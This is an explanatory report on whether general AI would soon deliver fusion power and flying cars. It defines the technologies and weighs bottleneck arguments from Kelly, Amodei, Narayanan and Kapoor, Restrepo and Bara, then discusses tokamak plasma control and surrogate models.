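# Whether general AI would soon deliver fusion power and flying cars, and the argument from bottlenecks

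## The question and the technologies it concerns

Fusion power is electricity made from the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they join together. A flying car is a vehicle that would let an ordinary person travel by air about as casually as by road. Engineers have worked on both for more than seventy years, but nobody yet buys fusion electricity and hardly anyone commutes by air, so people often cite the two when they complain that the future they expected never came. Lately people have also used them as test cases for artificial intelligence. Some leaders of AI companies expect general AI within a few years, and people who accept that forecast still disagree about whether fusion plants and flying cars would follow soon afterwards or only after decades. Part of the disagreement is about what words mean, and it helps to settle that part first.

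### What general AI includes

In this report, general AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work a skilled person can do. Such work includes designing a magnet, writing simulation code and drafting a licence application. Welding a vacuum vessel is mostly physical work, and published definitions differ on whether AGI must be able to do such tasks.

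The term "AGI" was originally tied more closely to industrial work than its present use suggests. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997. Gubrud's definition, which *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces, requires systems to be usable in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much economically valuable work is manual, so OpenAI's definition, read literally, may well require AGI to do physical work.

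Some other definitions of general AI do not require physical ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the standard at the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure a mind rather than its sensors and actuators. In the Levels of AGI framework, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, physical ability makes a system more general but is not required, according to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). In a separate Google DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues include control of "a body or robotic actuators" in their list of abilities, but they do not cover touch in detail because they think its importance for intelligent behaviour is still unclear. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "physical AGI" for a system that combines broad understanding with reliable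 action in the physical world and can solve unfamiliar real-world problems about as well as capable people can.

*Unsocial Intelligence* questions the exclusion of physical tasks, since they look no harder to specify than mental ones, and treats the choice as a judgement about which work has value. That may be right, but the choice also affects what AGI would mean for fusion and flying cars. A purely cognitive AGI could produce a complete design for a power station, but people would still have to build it unless the AGI came with capable robots. Two forecasters who agree on the date of AGI may therefore expect very different things of the ten years after it. The cognitive sense is the safer default, and forecasters who also assume robots ought to say so.

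### How fusion works and what energy gain measures

Atomic nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other. If two light nuclei come close enough in spite of this, a stronger force that acts only at very short range binds them into a heavier nucleus. Most projects plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. One nucleus of each makes a helium nucleus and a spare neutron, and these weigh slightly less than the original pair. The missing mass appears as energy, by Einstein's E = mc², and since c is the speed of light a very small loss of mass goes a long way. A gram of fuel could provide 90,000 kilowatt-hours, comparable to the heat from burning 11 tons of coal, according to Mumgaard and Schmidt (2026), in *How fusion energy and AI can power the next era of energy*. (Bob Mumgaard runs Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American fusion company; Eric Schmidt used to run Google.)

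Fusion needs heat because nuclei repel each other and have to collide very fast to get near enough to fuse. In a gas, faster particles mean a higher temperature. The Joint European Torus, an experimental machine at Culham in England, reached more than 150 million degrees Celsius, according to *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (Griffin, Wallace and Brown, 2026). At such temperatures the electrons have separated from the nuclei and the gas has become a plasma.

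Heat alone is not enough, because most collisions end with the nuclei bouncing apart. The plasma has to stay together while the nuclei keep colliding, but hot gas expands, and a plasma that touches a solid wall cools down and damages the wall. Tammy Ma of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the fuel must be dense enough and hot enough, for long enough. More density can make up for less time, and one of the two main methods holds very dense fuel briefly while the other holds much thinner fuel for longer.

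- **Magnetic confinement** holds a thin plasma for a long time. Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so a field of the right shape keeps them off the walls. The commonest such machine is the tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel surrounded by powerful magnets.
- **Inertial confinement** squeezes a tiny amount of fuel very hard and very briefly. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, lasers heat the inside of a small metal can, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a fuel capsule, the recoil drives the rest inwards, and the fuel burns before it has time to fly apart.

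Kim Budil, who directs Livermore, calls the magnetic method "low and slow" and her own laboratory's method "hot and fast".

Energy gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in. Where the input is measured can determine whether an experiment counts as a success or a failure. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy with an input of 2.05 megajoules. These figures, from The Daily Upside's *Will Power-Hungry AI Be the Catalyst for a Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough?*, give a Q of about 1.5. But as Budil makes clear, this input is the energy of the laser light, not the larger amount of electricity the lasers used to produce it.

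A power station has to produce more electricity than the whole plant draws. Suppose a fraction *a* of the electricity it draws reaches the fuel as heat, and the plant turns a fraction *b* of the fusion energy back into electricity. Each unit of electricity drawn then yields *a* × *b* × Q units, where Q is the ratio of fusion energy to the heat delivered to the fuel. If *a* is one half and *b* is two fifths, Q must reach 5 for the plant to break even. If lasers deliver only one hundredth of the electricity they draw, and *b* is unchanged, Q must reach 250. These fractions are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out pumps, cooling and the heating energy that a plant could recover, but it shows why a Q just above 1 is far too low for a power station. In Fox News' *Nuclear fusion advances, but challenges remain for power grid*, Mumgaard says, "Right now, the machines consume more energy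 than they produce." He adds that for now they yield learning.

### What counts as a flying car

People use the name for at least three machines, and they wait on different things.

The oldest type of flying car is the roadable aircraft, which drives on ordinary roads and flies with wings that fold or come off. It usually needs a runway, so its owner drives to an airfield, flies to another and drives on. It also has to be tolerable as both a car and an aeroplane, which is difficult because the weight that helps a car in a crash also has to be lifted in flight.

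Most people picture a flying car as a private aircraft that takes off vertically from a driveway or small pad, whether or not it can also drive. Helicopters already do this for the few people who can afford one and have learned to fly it. A flying car would be cheaper, quieter and easy enough for an ordinary driver to fly.

Most companies now in the field are building air taxis, which passengers pay to ride in rather than own. The usual vehicle is an eVTOL, an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Electric motors are small and simple enough for designers to spread several around the airframe, whereas a conventional helicopter relies on one large rotor and a heavy gearbox. Range is limited, however, because batteries store far less energy per kilogram than fuel does. An air taxi also needs type certification, an aviation regulator's approval of the design, before it can enter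 routine commercial passenger service.

People who say that flying cars are nearly here probably mean air taxis, while people who say that they never came probably mean the kind people would keep in their driveways, so both can be right.

### Four stages from idea to wide use

The same kind of confusion arises about when a technology can be said to exist. It can exist as a sound idea, one working machine, a product customers can legally buy, or a normal part of life, and decades can pass between one stage and the next.

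| Stage | Fusion power | Flying car |
|---|---|---|
| Working idea | Known physics and a worked-out design show that a plant could produce more electricity than it uses | Calculations show that the craft could carry its load over a useful distance |
| Prototype | One machine does it | One machine flies with a person aboard |
| Approved product | A licensed plant sells power to customers | A regulator has approved the design, and people can buy the craft or a seat in it |
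| Wide use | Fusion supplies a noticeable share of a grid | Ordinary people make ordinary trips by air |

Laser fusion shows how long the first gap can be. Budil said in a talk that John Nuckolls had the idea at Livermore about sixty years earlier, soon after the laser was invented, and predicted it would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. When the laboratory eventually succeeded, it used two million joules. That shot still wasn't a prototype in the table's sense, because it produced no electricity.

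Flying cars have the opposite history. The American engineer Moulton Taylor flew his Aerocar, a small car with detachable wings, in 1949 and won civil certification for it in 1956, but only a handful were ever built. Seventy years later, flying cars are still not widely used.

Which technology general AI would accelerate first depends on the stage of development. At the stage of the working idea it is plausibly fusion, because Griffin and colleagues describe much of plasma physics as still poorly understood, whereas small aircraft already fly. At the prototype stage it could easily be the flying car, since a team can build, test and alter a light aircraft for a small fraction of the cost of a tokamak. At the approval stage it could be either, depending on how quickly the authorities in each field accept evidence. Wide use may favour fusion again, because a fusion plant feeds an existing grid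 and people can use its power without changing anything, while flying cars need places to land, a way to manage crowded low airspace, and neighbours who will tolerate the noise.

Mumgaard's dates also differ by stage. He expects his company's first commercial plant to reach the grid in the early 2030s, but Blum (2026) reports in *Fusion power nearly ready for prime time as Commonwealth builds first pilot* that Mumgaard thinks fusion will take a couple of decades to become a key player in the world's power supply. A headline could fairly give either date as the arrival of fusion.

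Accelerating a technology means making it arrive sooner than it otherwise would have. If general AI appeared in 2029 and Mumgaard's plant opened on schedule a few years later, that would be a success for fusion, but it would be little evidence that general AI had accelerated it, because his company had announced the schedule before general AI appeared.

### The two expectations

Demis Hassabis holds the fast view about as strongly as anyone. He co-founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and recently moved from running it to being chief scientist at its parent company, Alphabet. He defines AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain and expects it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He has long described his plan as first solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else.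 At Stanford's business school in June 2026, he said the second step would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, or a century of change in a decade. The Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) reports the remark in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

Hassabis has been less exact about fusion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reports that he expects a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, with AI finding new materials that solve the energy problem through fusion or solar breakthroughs. The words about fusion are Lichtenberg's paraphrase, and the prediction as worded would come true if solar breakthroughs solved the energy problem without fusion.

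Mumgaard and Schmidt wrote in January 2026 that AI can speed up the design, operation and commercialization of fusion, and that construction in Virginia should lead to electricity on the grid by the early 2030s. Mumgaard gave representatives of the G20 countries the same date that September, according to IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026). He relies on specialized AI tools that already exist or are under development, not on general AI. They include a computer replica of his company's test machine and a Google DeepMind system to control its magnetic fields. He is also not an independent witness for Hassabis's view, because Google has invested in his company and agreed to buy power from it, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI will help get fusion from lab to grid* (2025).

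The strongest version of the fast view holds that the obstacles to a fusion plant are mostly unsolved problems, and that problems which seem to be about money or time are often about design. A better design would need fewer test machines, cheaper materials and less time to get regulatory approval. On this view, general AI could search for such designs with the capacity of millions of experts working without rest, so even the slow steps would take less time.

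Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, took the opposite view in a 2008 essay called "Thinkism", his name for the belief that greater intelligence alone would bring such advances quickly. The strongest short argument for the slow view is that even the millions of experts assumed in the fast view would have to learn how a real plasma behaves in a real machine, and someone would have to build the machine first. Steel takes time to make and install, materials take years to show how they age, and regulators will want to see test flights rather than a proof that the flights would go well. Once expert thinking is abundant, these steps take up nearly all the time that remains, and more thinking shortens them only a little.

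## The argument that experiments and institutions set the pace

In his blog post *Thinkism*, Kelly argued against people who expected the first smarter-than-human AI to remake the world within days. He quoted a scenario in which such an AI works out how to design artificial proteins in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives the parts of a tiny machine that can build better tiny machines. Kelly thought smarter-than-human AI was probably possible, but he accused people who believed this scenario of confusing intelligence with work. He wrote, for example, that no super AI could think about all the past nuclear experiments and come up with working fusion in a day.

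Kelly's sentence refers to nuclear *fission* experiments, and the same wording appears in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He presumably meant fusion, since experiments on splitting heavy nuclei would be the wrong evidence here. Physicists have decades of fusion data, so it is reasonable to ask whether a good enough mind could work out from it how to build a reactor.

### Why there is a minimum time

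Kelly's argument, filled in a little and applied to fusion, runs as follows.

1. Nobody can yet build a working fusion plant, partly because nobody knows enough about how the plasma, the materials and the machine will behave.
2. No intelligence, however great, could deduce all the missing knowledge from existing data.
3. Someone therefore has to run new experiments, often on apparatus that someone has to build first.
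4. Experiments and construction take calendar time, which is the time a physical or legal process takes whatever the intelligence of those waiting for it.
5. Some experiments have to follow others, because the result of one determines what the next should test.
6. There is therefore a minimum time to a working plant, and extra intelligence cannot get below it.

Kelly supports the second and third steps with particle physics. He says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He supports the fourth with biology, where a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed and experiments on living things take days, months or years. The argument extends to institutions, because a regulator's review and a utility's decision to buy also take calendar time, and they come after most of the experiments.

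The reasoning looks sound to me as far as it goes, but the conclusion is weaker than people sometimes think. It is consistent with a minimum time of three months or of thirty years. Showing that fusion can't be achieved in a day doesn't show that it can't be achieved in five years. Kelly doesn't claim that it does, and he writes that the rate of discovery "will hopefully be significantly accelerated". The slow view also requires that unavoidable waiting makes up a large part of the time the work takes now, and whether it does will vary by project.

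### What a fixed share of calendar time costs

Suppose AI shortens a share *p* of a project's time, and shortens it by a factor *s*. If the project used to take one unit of time, the shortened part now takes *p*/*s* and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in the 1960s that extra processors help a program very little when much of it has to run in sequence. For a research programme that would have taken ten years, it gives these totals:

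| Share that is calendar time | Thinking 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.09 years | 1 year |
| 40% | 7 years | 4.6 years | 4.06 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 9 years | 8.2 years | 8.02 years | 8 years |

If calendar time makes up 40% of the programme, the speed-up cannot exceed 2.5, and thinking ten times faster already achieves most of that. *Think Twice* (2013), a blog post replying to Kelly, calls it absurd that a mind running ten million times faster than ours should have a negligible effect on science. The effect would be large compared with having no AI, but such a mind would finish this programme only about three weeks sooner than one running a hundred times faster than ours.

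The 40% row also shows how Kelly and a fusion optimist could both be right. No AI could finish the programme in a day, or even in three years, but one that thought ten times faster would finish it in under five years. If the work would have taken forty years with the same shares, though, the minimum would be sixteen years. A century of progress in a decade, which Hassabis expects, requires a tenfold speed-up, and the formula rules that out for any project that spends more than a tenth of its time waiting.

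The formula works only if *p* is measured along the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and not as a share of all the hours people work. Suppose a team needs five years to design a component, and a regulator takes four years to review the site at the same time. If AI cuts the design work to six months, the project finishes only one year sooner, because the four-year review is then the longest chain.

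The larger weakness is the assumption that the calendar part stays at its old length. That length depends on how many rounds of testing are needed as well as how long each one takes. The four calendar years in the example might be four year-long rounds. An AI that could not shorten any round, but learned enough from each to need only two, would finish the programme in 2.6 years, with 0.6 spent on thinking and two on testing. That is a speed-up of almost four, well past the supposed limit of 2.5. Kelly's remarks about cell metabolism concern the length of a round and don't address how many rounds a better experimenter would need.

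### Ways to need fewer or shorter experiments

*Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experimentation: run each experiment faster, get more out of it, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones to run.

The case for better choices is that people often overlook what is already available to them. Ancient civilizations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, according to *Think Twice*, but as far as anyone knows the first one flew in 1783. Lenses existed for more than two thousand years before anyone developed them into a microscope that could show cells. So the existing data on a problem may contain more than anyone has noticed, and a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. The examples show that people can miss things for a very long time. But they were selected in hindsight from inventions that turned out to need only an idea,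 and the ratio of ten to a thousand is a guess.

The same post also cites an experiment by the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha, in which people correctly recognized 75% of face images that measured only 12 by 14 pixels. The post takes this as a sign that good judgement can need surprisingly little information. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the people in the study needed little from each picture after a lifetime of looking at faces. An AI would need comparable experience with plasmas to understand a new one from a few measurements.

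Running experiments in parallel already works well in drug research. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. This suits experiments that are small, cheap and independent of one another. A fusion team can run some of its experiments this way. For example, it can test three wall materials together instead of one after another, which saves two rounds. But it can't sensibly build the successor to a test machine before it knows what was wrong with the first, unless it can afford to build several successors and discard most of them.

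Miniature experiments have a similar limit, because some physical behavior changes with size. *Think Twice* suggests that instead of dropping weights from a tower, a researcher could drop a cell-sized diamond grain in a microscopic vacuum chamber thousands of times. Gravity works much the same way in both experiments. But a small plasma has a lot of surface for its volume and loses heat quickly, so it can't reproduce the behavior of a large one in every respect.

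Simulation could replace many tests altogether. Engineers design bridges by calculation because they know the relevant laws, and *Think Twice* expects an AI to add one field after another to what it can calculate. Kelly had already argued that people must still test a simulation against the real thing, and that this testing goes no faster than the real thing does. The post accepts that physical experiments are needed to check a model, so the two sides disagree about how much checking a simulation needs before anyone can rely on it. That must depend on the field, and bridge builders have had centuries to check their calculations.

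The post's best historical evidence is the Second World War, which it credits with producing radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. It estimates that innovation ran at perhaps three or four times the pre-war rate, a figure its author admits is subjective. The list is somewhat generous, since Britain had working radar stations before the war and a German jet flew just before it began. Still, the war shows that development times can shrink a great deal. This was partly due to money and labour. The Manhattan Project built plants for several methods of enriching uranium at once because nobody knew which would work. *Think Twice* assumes that an advanced AI would likewise amass resources and spend them on research, which is a much larger assumption than that it would be intelligent.

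### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly and his critics. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is about what he calls powerful AI, which is much stronger than general AI as defined earlier. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, run as millions of copies, and work at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body, but it could operate laboratory equipment and tell people what to do.

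Amodei applies an idea from economics to AI. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots hardly helps once it has run out of planes. He asks what limits progress when intelligence is plentiful, and names five limits.

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Hardware, animals and human conversations all take time, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
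- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out many shortcuts.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light.

The remark about particle physicists is almost the same as Kelly's about the collider, except that Amodei says a superintelligence might speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator. A turbulent plasma is chaotic, but an engineer usually cares more about its average behaviour than about an exact forecast. Under human constraints, Amodei mentions nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked but had much less impact than they might have had because of regulation or misplaced fears. They are about the closest existing technologies to fusion plants and flying cars, so human constraints deserve at least as much attention as the physics.

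Most of these limits can soften over time. An AI might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help build the instrument that supplies the missing data. Amodei therefore expects other inputs to limit intelligence heavily at first, but expects AI to find more and more ways round them later. In the formula, *p* rises over time. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader went further and asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way round them at all. I don't think anyone can be, but someone would still have to invent, build and test each way round, so it might not arrive quickly.

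Amodei gives numerical estimates for only some fields. He guesses that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could bring 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and hardware involve delays and must be repeated some minimum number of times.

The tenfold figure does not carry over to fusion, partly because it describes a whole field rather than a single project. If a field completes one five-year project every year, ten times as many teams could complete ten a year, but each project would still take five years. Amodei thinks many biological discoveries are independent enough for teams to pursue them in parallel like this. A first fusion power plant is more like one long project, and completing nine other projects alongside it would do little for a customer waiting for fusion power.

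His reasons for optimism about biology also fit fusion rather badly, though they fit small aircraft better. He notes that a small number of researchers make many of the big discoveries, that some discoveries could have come decades earlier, and that successful projects often had little money or support. His example of a late discovery is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known of the underlying bacterial system since the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone realized it could be used to edit genes. By contrast, the National Ignition Facility and the Joint European Torus are enormous machines with large staffs. A cheap, overlooked design for a fusion reactor may exist, and if so the returns to intelligence would be high, but fusion's history gives less reason to expect one than biology's does.

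### Adoption at human speed

After something is invented, its use still has to spread. The best-known case that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They distinguish invention (developing new AI methods), innovation (developing products that use those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process by which adoption grows). Diffusion of a disruptive technology may require firms to reorganize and governments to change laws, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is especially slow where mistakes endanger people.

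A later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stresses that benefits arrive when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. It argues that this would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because many limits on what AI can do lie outside the systems.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. At first, factory owners often replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else. The larger gains came after they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the building. Narayanan also reports that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These figures are probably out of date, and the use of early chatbots is poor evidence about how long a utility would take to order a new kind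 of power station.

His argument about learning is more useful here. He says AI developers have used up much of what the internet can teach, so AI now has to learn by doing, which it can only do where people have already adopted it. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. Something similar may apply to fusion plants, since operators will learn about breakdowns and maintenance mainly by running the plants.

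Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about the spread of AI, however, and fusion plants and air taxis are separate technologies that would have to spread afterwards, which adds a second delay. The first delay, while engineers take up AI, could be short in fusion, because companies such as Commonwealth Fusion Systems already use AI tools. The second depends on regulators, investors, landowners and passengers, who may behave much as they always have. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, disputes that gradual impacts would show AI to be continuous with past technologies. But it accepts that the impacts may arrive gradually, which is the claim that matters for the date of the first fusion plant.

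The time institutions take is less fixed than the time a chemical reaction takes. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, far faster than usual, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He notes that drugs with large, clear benefits get approved more easily, because trials need fewer patients to detect those benefits. An AI that produced a clearly safer design might shorten approval in the same way. However, governments were desperate for the vaccines, and there is far less urgency about flying cars.

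### When one input runs short

Economists have their own version of the argument, and it concerns how much gets made instead of how long a project takes. Let *x* be the amount of thinking available and *z* the amount of everything else, such as experiments, construction and materials. Each starts at 1. If the two are complementary inputs, meaning that neither can replace the other, output *Y* might follow this formula:

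*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*x* + 0.5/*z*)

When both are 1, output is 1. If thinking rises to 10 and nothing else changes, the sum in the brackets is 0.05 + 0.5, and output rises only to about 1.8. With unlimited thinking, the first term falls to zero and output reaches 2. The arithmetic is the same as in the speed-up formula with *p* set to one half.

The ceiling of 2 holds only while *z* stays at 1. If *z* doubles, the ceiling doubles too, and if both inputs rise tenfold, so does output. Once thinking has reached 10, a 1% increase in everything else raises output ten times as much as a 1% increase in thinking, so investors would have strong reason to fund laboratories, factories and machines. An economy with abundant AI would therefore probably soon start to increase *z*, though this might take years. General AI might also raise *z* directly, by designing robots that do the building.

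The ceiling also depends on how poorly the two inputs substitute for each other, which is often assumed. The table compares the formula above with two others, keeping *z* at 1 throughout. In the middle column, output is the square root of the product of *x* and *z*, a form widely used in economics and called Cobb–Douglas. In the last column, output is the simple average of the two, so thinking can fully replace everything else.

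| Amount of thinking | Formula above | Cobb–Douglas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Without limit | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The first column seems closest for a single fusion plant, since more thinking can't replace the steel. It is much less clear that it fits a whole economy over several decades. If fusion proves too slow, for instance, people can work on another source of electricity.

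Some economic models let users adjust the strength of bottlenecks. *GATE* (2025), from the research organization Epoch AI, simulates the economic effects of AI automation and has a setting for how far AI and human inputs complement each other. It also includes costs for expanding factories and computing quickly, and users can add an input, such as land, whose supply is fixed. The model would be little use for predicting when a fusion plant will be built, though, because it leaves out productivity gains from research unrelated to AI and does not separate manual tasks from cognitive ones.

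### Whether bottlenecks last

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks what happens to such limits in the very long run. A bottleneck usually means an input that limits a result however much the other inputs improve, but Restrepo uses the word more narrowly. He calls work a bottleneck if a limit on its amount would either keep output from growing without bound or make an extra unit of that work infinitely valuable. He calls all other work supplementary, because the economy can grow for ever while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate.

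In the table's first formula, output is stuck at 2 unless *z* grows, so *z* is a bottleneck. *z* is also a bottleneck in the Cobb–Douglas column, even though output has no ceiling there, because an extra unit of *z* becomes more and more valuable as thinking increases. In the plain average, an extra unit of *z* always adds one half, so *z* is supplementary. Restrepo's examples of likely bottlenecks include producing energy and advancing science, and he mentions mastering fusion as a task society might direct its computers to. His examples of supplementary work include hospitality and the arts, and he suspects that academic economics may be supplementary too.

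In Restrepo's model, people and computers can both do any kind of work. The amount done of a given kind is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power assigned to the work, and *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. His central premise is that general AI eventually makes *α* finite for every kind of work, physical work included. Computers would control whatever machines it requires, and *Q* then stands for a bundle of energy and computing. He also assumes that total computing power grows without bound.

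Computers therefore eventually do all the bottleneck work, alone or jointly with people. Otherwise, one essential kind of work would stay limited by the number of people while everything else expanded, and moving some computing power to it would raise output. Once computers do this work, output grows as fast as computing power. When they also do the science, output grows faster, at a rate of *g*(1 + 1/*β*), where *g* is the growth rate of computing power and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. For example, with *g* at 20% a year and *β* at 2, output would grow by 30% a year, which is extraordinarily fast but not the explosion that Kelly was arguing against.

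Restrepo discloses that he sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. His conclusion that every bottleneck eventually gives way doesn't establish the fast view, because his results describe where the economy is heading but not when it will get there. More importantly, his premise about physical work already assumes much of what the two sides dispute.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes that premise. Marc Bara teaches at ESADE Business School in Barcelona, and his paper is a short preprint. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find effortless, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often harder for machines than things people find difficult, such as mathematics. Bara accordingly splits work into cognitive and physical tasks, makes the physical ones far more expensive to automate, and lets *α* be infinite for some of them. (He describes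 Restrepo as assuming equal costs for every task. In fact Restrepo lets costs vary and requires only that they be finite, so the infinite cost is the real change.)

In Bara's version of the Cobb–Douglas formula, if an essential physical task can never be automated, people keep doing it and keep a fixed share of all income. Growth slows but does not stop. If cognitive and physical work have equal weight and the workforce's size and productivity stay constant, output grows half as fast as computing power. Under the first formula in the table, output would stop growing once it neared the ceiling. So people who agree that physical work is the bottleneck could still disagree about whether it halves growth or ends it.

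Bara also gives a numerical example in which physical tasks need ten million times as much computing as cognitive ones. Computing power grows by about 22% a year, cognitive work becomes automatable after 11.5 years, and physical work after 92. Those dates deserve very little weight. The example starts with 10²² computer operations a year, but Bara's introduction gives the same number for the world's AI capacity in FLOPS, which normally means operations per second. Converting that capacity to operations per year multiplies it by more than thirty million, and this correction alone would make physical work automatable in about six years. But the example also has only half a million full-time workers, and a workforce the size of the world's would delay that date by decades.

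Neither model accounts for time spent waiting. Restrepo and Bara both treat work as a quantity, so doubling the computing power doubles the work done. Some of the work in a fusion programme or in building aircraft does scale this way. But if a material needs five years of exposure in a reactor to show five years of damage, a tenfold increase in computing and a warehouse full of robots will not produce the result in six months. Speeding up the programme would require another test that gives the same information sooner, or a design that doesn't depend on the result.

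## Fusion: simulating and controlling the plasma

Testing a material can take years, but most tokamak plasmas last only seconds, and a team can often make another within the hour. Each run, which physicists call a shot or a discharge, leaves a detailed record that software can learn from. Plasma physics therefore suits AI better than the rest of fusion, and AI has helped most there so far.

### The control loop and how it fails

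A tokamak needs constant correction to hold its plasma. Sensors measure magnetic fields, temperatures and densities, and a computer compares the readings with the operators' targets and sends new commands to the magnet coils, heating systems and gas valves. At the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), a research machine in Lausanne, this cycle repeats 10,000 times a second. The speed matters because some disturbances grow within about a millisecond. A vertically stretched plasma keeps its heat better than a round one, for example, but once it drifts slightly up or down, it drifts faster and faster until it hits the wall.

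Engineers traditionally work out the coil currents for a desired plasma shape in advance. They then add simple feedback controllers, each correcting one quantity, and tune them so that they don't interfere with each other. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes such controllers as usually effective but laborious to redesign whenever physicists want a new shape.

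When control fails badly, the plasma can no longer be confined. In this sudden event, called a disruption, the plasma dumps its heat on the walls and its electric current dies within milliseconds, putting large magnetic forces on the vessel. Griffin and colleagues count disruptions among the biggest obstacles to a future power plant. Larger plasmas store more energy, so disruptions are more dangerous in larger machines. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) write in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the inner surfaces of ITER, the tokamak that 35 nations are building in France. ITER's goal is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating delivered to the plasma, a Q of 10, for more than 300 seconds.

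The leading cause of disruptions is the tearing instability. Magnetic field lines in a tokamak wind around the ring on nested surfaces, like the layers of an onion. On some surfaces, a line closes on itself after a few turns, and there the plasma's electrical resistance can let field lines break and rejoin to form pockets called magnetic islands, which let heat leak outwards. If an island grows and stops rotating, a disruption often follows. ITER's planned operation makes this more likely, because the most vulnerable surface lies close to the wall and the plasma rotates slowly.

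AI models can already identify past disruptions in the records with high accuracy. Griffin and colleagues think that predicting future disruptions on more powerful machines, early enough to stop them, is still an open problem.

### How a surrogate model is made

Control software has to respond within milliseconds, but the most detailed plasma simulations take weeks on a supercomputer and many months without one. The usual remedy is a surrogate model, an AI model trained to reproduce a slow simulation's output in a fraction of the time.

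To make a surrogate, a neural network that imitates a simulation code but runs much faster, researchers choose the code and the outputs they care about, such as how fast turbulence carries heat outwards. They run the code many times, varying the inputs to cover the conditions of interest, and train the network to give the same outputs for the same inputs. They then test the network on runs they kept out of the training. They also need to compare it with a real plasma, because a surrogate can at best match the code it copies, including any errors in how that code models turbulence.

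At an ITER workshop in April 2026, Tom Gibbs of the chip company Nvidia estimated that surrogates are between a thousand and a million times faster than conventional codes. This is a supplier's estimate, which ITER did not measure. Gibbs also said that a detailed simulation takes hundreds or thousands of GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while a surrogate takes milliseconds. Those figures imply a much larger gain, since a hundred hours is 360 million times as long as a millisecond. He may have been comparing elapsed times in his first estimate, because a simulation finishes much sooner when a thousand processors share it.

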